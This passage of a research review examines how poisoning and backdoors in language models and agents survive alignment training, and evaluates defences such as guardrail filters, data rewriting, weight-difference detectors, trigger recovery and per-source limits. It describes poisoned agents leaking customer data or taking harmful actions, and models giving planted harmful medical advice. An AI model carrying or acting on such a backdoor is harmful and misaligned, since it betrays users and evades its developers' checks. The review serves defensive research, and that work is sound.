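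The backdoor was weak straight after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. Clean supervised fine-tuning then taught the model that format, which made the backdoor usable. Ordinary tests did not reveal it, because the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on general benchmarks and command-line tasks, and they almost never ran the command without the trigger.

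Larger models kept the backdoor better. With the file path as the trigger, the final success rate was 13.1% for the model with 600 million parameters, 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for the one with 4 billion. The researchers expect models the size of commercial ones to be at least as vulnerable, but lacked the budget to test this.

These rates come from poison that stated the attacker's rule in prose. When the poison consisted of sample conversations instead, the largest model's final rate was only 3.2%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggests that clean conversations can overwrite a response pattern learned from other conversations, but may teach an agent to use tools without correcting a false "fact" learned from prose. This is only a possible explanation, but it fits the trigger-frequency argument if the clean data never contradicted the rule.

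### Harm that ordinary tests can reveal

A bias that needs no trigger is easier to correct because ordinary prompts bring it out. In an earlier example, 50 false conversations and 200 honest ones about a rare pattern of symptoms led the checker to give bad advice 20% of the time. A test with 200 questions about the pattern would show about 40 bad answers. If the company added 800 correct conversations about the pattern and retrained, the rate would fall to 50/1,050, or about 5%. Those 800 conversations would make up only 0.4% of a set of 200,000 alignment examples.

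The company would still have to test the right symptoms, and the same test would miss a backdoor that depends on a phrase.

Alignment training can remove a bias from a model's answers to ordinary prompts but leave some of it in answers to prompts that resemble the bad training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They built on emergent misalignment, a known effect in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless chats.

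After all 10,000 chats, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. When it was also instructed to format its answers as Python code, 0.41% of them were misaligned, ten times the rate without the instruction. The original model gave no misaligned answers. Most of the remaining misalignment came from two of the eight questions. The code format became a trigger because the insecure examples had all involved code, although nobody had chosen it as one.

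A rate of 0.41% is low, so the chats had mostly worked as the researchers hoped. Training on the chats last may have helped, because no bad examples remained to reinforce the link with code. When the researchers instead mixed the chats with insecure code in a single training set, a set with 20% insecure code led to 22.3% misaligned answers under the same formatting instruction, but less than 0.4% on the standard questions.

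### Rewards that do not measure the harm

Even if the trigger does appear during alignment training, a reward that ignores the planted behaviour will not correct it. Suppose an agent leaks data in a share *q* of the sessions that contain the trigger. It completes its task in a share *s*_leak of the sessions in which it leaks, and in a share *s*_honest of those in which it doesn't. If the reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, training pushes the agent towards leaking in proportion to

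*q*(1 − *q*)(*s*_leak − *s*_honest)

If an agent sends a customer's details to a stranger and then finishes the order as usual, the leak doesn't change its chance of success. The last factor is then zero, so training doesn't push the agent away from leaking, however many prompts contain the trigger. If leaking helped the agent finish the order, training would encourage it.

Boisvert and colleagues used this kind of reward to train a poisoned shop agent with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. In GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times, and training makes the actions in the more successful attempts more likely. After three passes through 200 clean shop tasks, the agent completed 45.3% of its test tasks, up from 35.4%. The attack's success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

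Boisvert and colleagues conclude that the reward gave no signal against the hidden behaviour. But none of the 200 tasks contained the trigger, so the agent presumably had little reason to leak during this training, and even a penalty for leaks would rarely have applied. The result supports the trigger-frequency argument at least as much as the reward argument. Researchers could separate the two by putting the trigger in some of the tasks and comparing a reward for completing the task with one that also penalises leaks.

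A better reward might not work quickly either. With the trigger present, the agent leaked in 99.7% of sessions. If it made eight attempts at each triggered task, only about 2% of the groups would contain an attempt without a leak. In the other groups, every attempt would receive the same penalty, so the penalty would have no effect, because GRPO learns from differences within a group. A developer might first need to use supervised fine-tuning on some correct examples.

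Some harmful actions lower a task-completion reward, as when the web agent abandoned its tasks to visit the attacker's site. Reinforcement learning on tasks that contain the trigger would probably discourage that behaviour. Task-completion rewards are therefore weakest against backdoors that don't interfere with the task, which are the kind an attacker would choose anyway.

### Refusing harmful requests and giving the right diagnosis

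Much alignment training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a weapon. A patient who asks about a headache has made no harmful request, and the right response is to answer. Whether the answer contains the right diagnosis is a separate matter. For a prompt *x*, the probability that a model gives a particular answer *y* is

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(answers | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, answers)

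Refusal training mainly changes the probability that the model answers at all. It lowers that probability for harmful requests but should leave it near 1 for a question about a headache. The poison changes which answer the model gives, making "rest at home" more likely than "go to hospital". Refusal examples contain no information about which of these answers is right.

Training on helpful answers can correct the second factor, but only if it includes similar symptoms and the people or models judging the answers can recognise the mistake. A poisoned answer may be polite, well organised and suitably cautious, so a rater without medical training might prefer it to a blunt but correct one. A reward model trained on such ratings would reward the wrong diagnosis. The clinical models in the study by Yang and colleagues gave plausible reasons for harmful advice, which would make this misjudgement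 more likely.

A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is therefore an easier target for alignment training than one that makes it give wrong diagnoses, because the developer's ordinary safety data at least concerns the right behaviour. Souly and colleagues cite a pretraining experiment by Zhang and colleagues that is consistent with this. Backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests mostly disappeared during later alignment training, while backdoors that made them produce gibberish survived. Backdoors that cause wrong diagnoses may be more like the gibberish ones, since refusal data targets neither.

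### Alignment data from attackers

The trigger-frequency argument depends on the few alignment prompts with the trigger having good answers. If an attacker can contribute alignment data, those answers are likely to be bad. Suppose an attacker adds 20 poisoned examples to the set of 200,000, where on average only 0.02 honest prompts contain the trigger. The poisoned examples outnumber those honest prompts by 1,000 to 1. *L*_with is then the average loss on the attacker's examples, so reducing it strengthens the backdoor.

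Souly and colleagues' Llama experiment was an attack of this kind, since the poisoned examples were in the same safety training set as the refusals. The malicious annotator in Rando and Tramèr's study also poisoned safety data. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often collect fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, although researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than the feasibility of poisoning web pages. Adding good examples to the same set may not help, since clean answers to similar tasks strengthened the poison in Clarke and colleagues' reward-hacking experiment.

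An attacker can also renew a backdoor that clean training has weakened. In the symptom checker, about 60 new poisoned conversations would raise the rate of bad advice from 29% back to 80%. A company that continually trains on user data could go through this cycle many times, so it would have to remove the effect of the attacker's old examples and also keep new ones out.

### When safety training did remove a backdoor

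Some experiments weakened or nearly removed backdoors with far fewer examples than the trigger-frequency argument implies, and without including the trigger in them. As a stand-in for alignment training, Souly and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3.5-turbo with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. Training on 100 or more such examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero.

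The choice of questions may explain this. A model already answers English questions in English, so training on more of them changes it little. It would normally answer a German question in German, so training it to answer in English requires a large change, and that change works against the tendency that the trigger switches on. If this explanation is right, a developer can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing the trigger, but has to know or guess the planted behaviour. The behaviour would be easier to guess if it breaks a general rule than if it is false advice about one drug.

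*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication of the Sleeper Agents experiment, found that whether later training removed the backdoor depended on many details. The researchers trained Llama models until they repeated the hateful sentence every time the trigger appeared. They then fine-tuned the models on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in which the assistant talked like a pirate.

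In the table, "reasoning" means the model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing the clean training answers, and the researchers deleted the scratchpad before training. Adam and SOAP are optimizers.

| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Reasoning, Adam | mostly removed | removed |
| Llama 70B | No reasoning, Adam | remained | removed |
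| Llama 70B | Reasoning, SOAP | remained | removed |
| Llama 8B | Reasoning, Adam | remained | mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No reasoning, Adam | remained | remained |

The smaller model had the most durable backdoor, and backdoors were more durable in the versions without reasoning. Both results conflict with what Hubinger and colleagues reported, though they compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, not for supervised fine-tuning. The replication also used models that had already had safety training, unlike the original Claude models.

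Training the models to answer like pirates probably worked better for the same reason as training them to answer German questions in English. Both changed how the model responded to nearly every prompt, including prompts with the trigger. But when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. Sometimes a backdoor also disappeared early in training and returned as the same training continued. A developer who tested the model in between would have wrongly concluded that the training had removed the backdoor.

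To remove the backdoors, the researchers used higher learning rates than usual for models of this size, and the models' scores on general tests fell noticeably. Training on pirate answers at a learning rate of 0.0003 removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, while a rate of 0.0001 took more than ten times as long. However, training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoors from three similar models built by other people, with little loss of ability. More training on a backdoor generally made it harder to remove, so a small amount of poison from an outsider might produce a less durable one.

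### Removing an unknown backdoor by planting another

A developer can't put an unknown trigger in the alignment data, but can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore it. In experiments by Bouger and colleagues, this training often weakened other backdoors too. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing any one of the backdoors for German, upper case and lower case also removed the one for French. In a model that had learned its French and German backdoors during pretraining, removing either one removed the other.

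The two backdoors that produced fixed sentences stayed almost fully active when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. Removal spread further to other backdoors when a larger share of the training texts contained the known trigger. Bouger and colleagues also compared how each round of training changed the model's internal activity. A backdoor usually stayed active until these changes closely resembled those that removing it directly would have caused, and then its success rate dropped sharply.

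Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that all eight triggers consisted of three unusual words. The models may have learned to ignore any group of three unusual words, which would help little against a trigger such as a symptom or a writing style.

Huang and colleagues used more varied triggers in tool-using agents based on Qwen3-8B. Some triggers depended on the user's location or IP address, and others on the request's language or formality. The planted actions included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. The defender added a second backdoor without knowing anything about the first, then trained the agent to behave normally when the second trigger appeared.

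Planting the second backdoor alone erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In 15 others, the first attack still worked more than 15% of the time. In 19, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's planted action instead. This redirection was common when the two triggers were of the same type, and the original attack never survived in those cases.

Training the agent to ignore the second trigger removed most of what was left. In 35 of 40 tests, the original attack's success rate fell below 5%. When the training taught the agents simply to carry on with the user's request, their success rate on ordinary tasks fell by about 4 percentage points.

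Attackers can make this defence less effective by planting several backdoors. When an agent had two to four, the defender erased only about 36% of them by adding another. Training the agent to ignore the added trigger still removed 19 of 21 original backdoors. If the defender somehow knew one of the original triggers, removing that backdoor also removed 52 of 60 others. Knowing the internet-address trigger helped least.

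Removal was probably easier in this experiment because Huang and colleagues had trained their agents to announce each trigger with a set phrase before acting, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. The announcements let them measure separately whether an agent recognised a trigger and whether it carried out the attack, but they also gave similar backdoors a common step. A real attacker would have no reason to include such an announcement.

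The announcements also showed that an agent can stop carrying out an attack and still recognise its trigger. When the defender trained agents to acknowledge the second trigger and decline the harmful action, the agents still announced the trigger every time. In one agent whose original attack had stopped working, Huang and colleagues found traces of the old trigger in the model's middle layers. They did not test whether a few new poisoned examples could reconnect that trigger to the harmful action.

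## Filtering the data and testing the model for poison

Later training often leaves poison in place, so a company also needs ways to keep it out of the training data or to find it before it does harm. The company can screen or rewrite the data, change how it trains the model, compare the trained model with the original, check the model's answers while people use it, and limit how much any one source contributes. Most tests of these defences used small open models.

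### Screening agent traces with guardrail models

Li and colleagues point out that organisations often collect instruction data from crowds and open-source communities, and that it is hard to vet. One shortcut is to run a guardrail model over every example and discard whatever it flags. Boisvert and colleagues tried this with four guardrail models on their poisoned agent data. The table separates examples an attacker supplied directly from those a teacher agent recorded in an environment the attacker had edited. "False alarms" is the share of clean examples that the model flagged.

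| Guardrail model | Setting | Supplied poison caught | False alarms | Environment poison caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | Web | 3.2% | 0.6% | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| AprielGuard | Tools | 4.3% | 6.3% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Web | 7.5% | 9.3% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Tools | 7.8% | 51.8% | 20.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | Web | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
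| Qwen3Guard | Tools | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Granite Guardian | Web | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Granite Guardian | Tools | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

When the attacker supplied the traces, every model caught less than 8% of the poisoned examples. AprielGuard did much better on web data from the edited pages, which still contained the attacker's hidden instructions. It caught 69.3% of the 1,242 poisoned examples with no false alarms.

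At that rate, about 380 poisoned examples would remain (Boisvert and colleagues give 372). In their experiment with supplied web data, 225 examples were the fewest that had any effect, and 454 worked almost every time. So the remaining examples could still plant a backdoor, although nobody trained an agent on the filtered data to check. A filter would have to catch 82% of the 1,242 to leave only 225.

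GPT-OSS-Safeguard, the most sensitive filter on the tool data, caught 20.8% of the 200 poisoned traces but also flagged half of the 3,800 clean ones. Discarding everything it flagged would have raised the poison share from 5% to 7.7%. It would also have left 158 poisoned traces, when 100 were enough in the direct attack. The filter reacted to addresses and credit card numbers, which are normal in a shop's conversations. It often flagged a customer's message instead of the tool output with the injected instructions, which Boisvert and colleagues counted as a miss.

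An imperfect filter can still help by forcing the attacker to submit more poison. If it catches a share *d* of the poisoned examples, the attacker has to submit 1/(1 − *d*) times as many to get the same number through. At AprielGuard's best detection rate, that is a little over three times as many. In the logistic model of the symptom checker, cutting the poisoned conversations from 100 to 31 would lower the rate of bad advice on triggered urgent cases from 80% to about 16%. If the filter catches only 7.8% of the poison, the attacker needs only about 8% more examples.

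### Why a single step is hard to judge

Guardrail models mostly check for content that is harmful in itself. In the poisoned shop traces, the harmful step is a call to a tool that sends customer data to a web address. The same call could be correct if the customer had asked the shop to pass an order to a delivery company. To tell the two apart, a filter needs the customer's request and some information about the address. Boisvert and colleagues recommend filters that use the whole session and the user's goal, but they did not build one.

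Medical answers present a similar problem. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4 was less than 1% accurate at distinguishing malicious answers from clean ones. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so the figure probably means that GPT-4 recognised almost none of the malicious answers. Some patients have good medical reasons to avoid a vaccine, so an answer that argues against vaccination is not obviously wrong without the patient's record.

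Reading whole conversations would still miss poison like the number lists, which look harmless from beginning to end.

### Rewriting every training example

A company that can't tell which examples are poisoned could rewrite all of them. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, describe a method that starts from a collection of trusted texts. For each training example *x*, it finds the trusted texts *b* with the highest similarity

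φ(*x*) · φ(*b*) / (‖φ(*x*)‖ ‖φ(*b*)‖)

where φ turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A language model receives these texts together with the example and writes a safe version of it, and the company fine-tunes on the rewritten examples. Rewriting can remove the trigger, the harmful answer or both.

Halloran and Bhatt tested their method against five backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, using four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They compared it with a version that rewrites without trusted texts, and with defences that act at other stages. CROW changes the training so that the model's layers respond more consistently to small disturbances. CleanGen looks for suspicious tokens as the model writes an answer. Quantization stores the weights less precisely to try to disrupt the backdoor. The times in the table cover one attack on an 8-billion-parameter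 model, from preparing the data to answering the test questions.

| Defence | Average attack success rate | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with trusted texts | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting without trusted texts | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| CROW | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| CleanGen | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |
| Quantization | 71.5% | 4.7 minutes |

A company rewrites the data only once, before training, whereas CleanGen slows every answer. It made answering the test questions take almost 100 times as long.

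Rewriting with trusted texts reduced the attacks more than any other defence on average, but it left a rate of 30.7%, which is still high for a deployed model. The rate ranged from 16.5% for one Qwen model to 44.6% for the largest Llama. Halloran and Bhatt also prove that trusted texts make a safe rewrite more likely, but the proof doesn't establish how much more likely, so it sets no limit on how much poison gets through.

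The method also worked on poison without a trigger, reducing its effect by 55% on average. These attacks, too, made models comply with harmful requests. A rewriter can turn an answer to a dangerous request into a refusal with little information about the subject, but to correct "rest at home" for a severe headache, it would need the right medical advice. Trusted texts about the same symptoms might provide that advice, but Halloran and Bhatt did not test false medical advice.

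### Removing examples with unusually influential words

SCOUT, the defence by Afane and colleagues, looks for single words that have too much influence on a label. It first trains a small temporary classifier on part of the data. For a word *w* in a text *x*, and a label *c* that the attacker may want, it calculates

influence = score_c(*x*) − score_c(*x* without *w*)

where the score is the classifier's support for the label before it converts scores to probabilities. SCOUT averages this influence over all the examples with label *c* that contain the word. It then removes the examples with that label that contain any of the most influential words, and the developer trains the real model on the rest. Using the temporary classifier adds 19% to 32% to the training time.

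In the attack that made symptom classifiers diagnose high blood pressure, SCOUT lowered the success rate from 69–96% to 25–31%. In the attack that made chat models recommend a particular provider, it lowered the average success rate across seven models from 76% to 30%. The largest of these models, with about a billion parameters, still made the planted referral in 52.3% of tests, down from 90.3%.

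SCOUT worked less well when the trigger was a biblical writing style. The attack still succeeded 42% to 67% of the time, probably because no single word marks the style.

The developer also has to know which label the attacker wants. Otherwise, the symptom classifier would need 22 rounds of filtering, one for each condition. Each round would remove some examples even from clean data, because some words always rank as the most influential, and many of those words would be real signs of the condition. Afane and colleagues tested poison shares of 5% to 10%, far above the 0.25% in the symptom checker example, and left most free-form writing tasks to later research.

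### Changing how the model trains

Stopping training early gives each poisoned example fewer chances to change the weights. The 2023 attack by Wan and colleagues was much weaker after two passes through the data than after ten. But Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama with one pass, and Boisvert and colleagues planted one in a web agent with two passes. Early stopping therefore looks like a weak defence, and it also leaves the model less time to learn from the clean examples.

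*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) takes an approach similar to that of Huang and colleagues, who planted a second backdoor and then trained the agent to ignore it. In this paper, the developer adds a trigger during training so that the model comes to represent it and the attacker's trigger in the same way, then trains the model further to break this shared representation. The paper reports much lower attack success rates in several models, with little loss of the ability to follow instructions.

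An attacker can also release a model that behaves safely until somebody fine-tunes it on ordinary data, and then behaves harmfully. Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, address this with Lookahead Defense, which uses the model's safe behaviour before fine-tuning as a reference. It stores 50 harmful requests, the released model's response to each, and a harmless version of each request.

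Before every training step, the method calculates what the step would do to these responses. For request *i*, let *δ_i* be the amount by which the step would raise −log *p* of the stored response to the harmful request, compared with the released model. Let *ε_i* be the amount by which it would lower −log *p* of the same response to the harmless version. Training then reduces

*L*_task + *μ* · average of [max(0, *δ_i*) + max(0, *ε_i*)]

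where *μ* sets the strength of the penalty. The first penalty applies if a refusal of a harmful request becomes less likely, and the second if the model becomes more likely to refuse the harmless version. When neither happens, the model trains as usual.

In one tool-using agent, ordinary fine-tuning led to harmful actions in 93.9% of tests, and Lookahead Defense reduced this to 3.5%. The agent's score on ordinary tasks barely changed, from 85.9% to 85.5%. With the defence, the highest rate of harmful actions in any agent was 14.2%, in a model that operates software by looking at the screen. That model's rate was 23.3% before any fine-tuning and 80.3% after fine-tuning without the defence.

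A developer could also add the 50 requests and safe responses directly to the training data. This removed the harmful behaviour from a Qwen3 language model, but the model then refused 44% of harmless test requests, compared with 2% with Lookahead Defense.

These results apply to a poisoned model fine-tuned on clean data. If the poison is in the user data instead, the stored requests probably won't contain the attacker's trigger or mention the targeted symptoms, so the penalty may never apply. Some protection might still carry over. Lee and colleagues also tested models released with a triggered backdoor. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 0% to 6% with the defence and 63.5% to 74.5% without it. But those backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, the behaviour the stored examples correct. A false diagnosis would resemble those examples much less.

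### Reading the change in the weights

Fine-tuning starts from a known model, so a company can subtract the old weights from the new ones and study the difference. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use this difference to recognise inputs that activate a backdoor. For a weight matrix *W*, they decompose the change

Δ*W* = *W*_new − *W*_old = Σ σ_i *u_i* *v_i*ᵀ

into separate directions. The directions with the largest σ_i account for most of what fine-tuning changed. The method takes 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer. While the model runs, it measures how closely the model's internal activity lines up with each direction, and it raises an alarm when an input falls outside the range of earlier inputs.

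Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of backdoor and training method. In six, the method caught every response to a prompt with the trigger. In the other three, it caught 99.8%, 93.3% and 66.7%. They attribute the 66.7% to trigger words that were also common in the ordinary conversations used to set the normal range. The method raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs.

The false-alarm rate depends on how many ordinary inputs the method has already processed. If it has processed *n* − 1 of them, the next input of the same kind has about a 1/*n* chance of being the highest so far in any one direction and a 1/*n* chance of being the lowest. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the limit is 0.26% after a million inputs and 26% after 10,000. After 1,000 inputs, the limit is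 uninformative because it exceeds 100%.

Boisvert and colleagues tried the method on their poisoned agents with less suitable data. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless tasks for the tool-using agent and 100% of those for the web agent, so the perfect detection rate means little.

They blame a mismatch between the inputs used to set the normal range and those in the test. For the tool-using agent, they set the range with 1,000 examples, mostly of general tool use, then tested the method on airline bookings. The small number of examples may also have contributed. For the web agent, they used 10,000 traces, which by the formula is too many for the number alone to explain why every harmless task set off an alarm. The method may therefore suit a chat service with a large, steady flow of similar conversations better than a new agent with few sessions.

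Yang and colleagues found that poisoned medical models had somewhat larger weights in the small add-on that fine-tuning had trained. They tried to repair a poisoned Llama-3.3 70B by scaling each of these weights *x* to

*x*(1 − *α*e^(−*x*))

with *α* between 0.002 and 0.016. In the task of ordering unnecessary X-rays, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 72%. The repair did less for the tasks in which the attack worked best.

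The reason for the improvement is unclear. Yang and colleagues say that the formula shrinks large weights more than small ones, but the printed version does the opposite for positive weights. It also changes most weights by less than 2%. The clean version of the model ordered X-rays for 87.6% of patients, so if the 72% measures the same thing, the scaling did more than undo the poison. Yang and colleagues also note that weight sizes are hard to interpret without a comparable clean model. A hospital that downloads a single model would not know which sizes are normal.

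### Finding the trigger itself

An alarm about one suspicious input does not tell a company what phrase sets off the backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a way to find part of the phrase without running the suspect model. The method takes each token *k* in the vocabulary and uses the original model to find the numbers *x*(*k*) that this token sends into an early layer. It then calculates

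σ(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* · *x*(*k*)‖

which measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to the token.

The raw values mostly reflect the original model. When Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tuned models, their values for the same tokens had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore uses several clean fine-tuned models to find the average *μ*(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*) for each token, and ranks the tokens by

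*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − *μ*(*k*))/*s*(*k*)

Khilar settled on the procedure before testing it on 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. In every test, the top-ranked token out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 was part of the trigger phrase. The adjusted ranking found the trigger in all three backdoors where Khilar compared it with the raw ranking, which found none.

To use the method, a company needs the original model, at least five clean fine-tuned versions of it and a separate reference model. A company that regularly fine-tunes the same model might have these, if it can be sure that the earlier versions are clean. The method returns a single token, so it couldn't identify a trigger that was a writing style.

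The experiments were also limited. The models had at most 0.5 billion parameters and were all trained on the same artificial question-answering task, with triggers in 12.5% of the training examples. Another weight-based detector that Khilar cites separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than chance at 7 billion. Khilar's method can also fail completely against an attacker who knows how it works.

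Finding the trigger does not repair the model. When Khilar restored every weight that the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. But a company that knows the trigger could search its training data for the phrase and include it in corrective training. Khilar also cites a detector that works by running the suspect model. It found 36 of 41 backdoored models without a false alarm.

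### An audit for poison without a trigger

When the poison has no trigger phrase, a company has to find the subject the attacker chose. *Localize-and-Detect* does this by comparing a fine-tuned model's answers with the original model's. It needs the probabilities that both models give to possible next tokens, but not access to the weights or the training data.

The audit starts with a list of 141 tasks. At each position in an answer, let *p* and *q* be the two models' probabilities for the next token, and let *m* be their average. The audit calculates

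*D* = ½ Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*)

which is zero if the models agree and grows as they diverge. It keeps the three tasks with the highest average *D*. For these tasks, it collects answers from both models and searches for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's.

The main test used 108 versions of a Llama model, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The attack worked well in 53 of them, meaning that at least 60% of the answers to the targeted task contained the planted content. The audit correctly identified the targeted task for 45 of these 53, and for 56 of all 108. It raised a false alarm on one of 30 clean models.

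Both stages were necessary. Without the comparison with the original model's answers, the search flagged nearly every poisoned model but also 28 of the 30 clean ones. Searching all 141 tasks instead of the top three flagged 21 clean models, because ordinary fine-tuning also makes some phrases more common.

The list has to include the targeted task. When the researchers removed that task, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. More varied clean data also made the targeted task harder to find. In a test with 12 poisoned models, the audit identified the right task for eight when the clean data covered 20 tasks, but for at most two when it covered 40 or 100. Checking the top ten tasks brought the number back to eight but took about three times as much work.

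For a symptom checker, the list could consist of common complaints instead of tasks, but the audit would still miss many dangerous biases. If the checker gave the wrong advice to 20% of people with certain symptoms, the audit would not flag this because the rate is well below the 60% threshold. The audit also ignores phrases that the original model uses on the same subject, and bad advice may use those phrases. For this reason, it missed two successful attacks that planted the word "Birds" in poems.

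### Checking answers and actions in use

Alber and colleagues, who poisoned pretraining data with medical misinformation, also developed a way to check a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical terms and the known relationships between them. The check works with any model because it uses only the text of the answer. According to NYU Langone, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation, worked in nearly real time, and can run on consumer hardware.

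The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports an F1 score of 85.7% for the check. F1 combines the share of harmful content that a check catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The F1 score and the share of harmful content caught together imply that about 80% of the alarms were correct.

The share of flagged answers that are actually harmful would fall sharply if harmful answers were rare. If half of the answers in the simulation were harmful, the check flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. In a service where one answer in 1,000 is harmful, the same rates would produce around 250 false alarms for every harmful answer caught. A hospital could still use the check to decide which answers need a second look, but it could not block every answer the check flags.

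The check should work for false claims about drugs, such as the recommendation to combine ibuprofen with warfarin. It seems less suited to dangerous advice that doesn't state a false relationship. For example, "rest at home" is good advice for a cold but bad advice for a sudden, severe headache, and an order for an unnecessary scan may contain no false statement.

A company could also ask every question twice, in different words, and treat conflicting answers as a warning. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the questions to their poisoned models, the attack success rate fell by an average of 42.7 points for GPT-4o and 16.9 points for Llama-3.3 70B. But when the poisoned training questions had already varied in wording, the rate fell by an average of only 10.5 points for GPT-4o and rose by 1.1 points for Llama. Patients describe their symptoms in many ways, so poisoned conversations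 in real user data could be closer to this second case.

Agents need checks on what they do as well as what they write. Boisvert and colleagues used two guardrail models, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, to inspect what their environment-poisoned agents saw and the actions they chose. The tool-using agent still leaked data in 100% of tests with either guardrail. The web agent's rate fell from 91.7% to 84.6% with LlamaFirewall and stayed about the same with Granite Guardian.

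### Limiting what one source can contribute

A company can reduce the harm from undetected poison by limiting how many examples each user contributes. In the earlier example of a rare pattern of symptoms, 50 false conversations and 200 honest ones led to bad advice 20% of the time. If all 50 came from one account and the company accepted at most two conversations per account on the same symptoms, the rate would fall to 2/202, or about 1%. Few honest patients would have more than two conversations about the same rare symptoms, so the company would lose little good data.

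The attacker could get the rate back to 20% with 25 accounts. A limit therefore works only as well as the company's defences against fake accounts. It would help more in a hospital system, where each account belongs to a known patient, than in a system where accounts are free and anonymous.

Limiting the number of traces that contain the same page involves a harder trade-off. In the earlier example of the clinic-search agent, one edited page appeared in 600 of 1,000 recorded sessions and produced 96 poisoned traces. A limit of ten would leave at most ten poisoned traces, and probably only two. But the company would also lose several hundred unpoisoned traces and would have to record new sessions in which the teacher used other pages.

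These figures come from calculations rather than experiments. Yang and colleagues recommend using only fine-tuned models from trusted sources, and Boisvert and colleagues call for filters designed to find traces from compromised websites and tools. Neither group tested its recommendation.

To enforce limits, the company must record where each example came from, including the account, the date, and any pages or tools involved. If an audit finds one bad conversation, the company can use these records to find everything else from the same account, remove it all and retrain from an earlier version of the model. Searching by content alone can fail, as it would have for most of the planted years in Sun and colleagues' experiment. The records cannot show that an example is poisoned, and keeping them means storing more information about who wrote what, which is a particular concern with medical conversations.

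Trusted data that no outsider can edit has more experimental support, because several of the defences depend on it. Halloran and Bhatt measured its value most directly, by comparing rewriting with and without trusted texts. Watch the Weights needs ordinary inputs to set its normal range, and Khilar's method needs clean fine-tuned models. The trusted data must also be updated as people's use of the model changes, or harmless new tasks may trigger false alarms.
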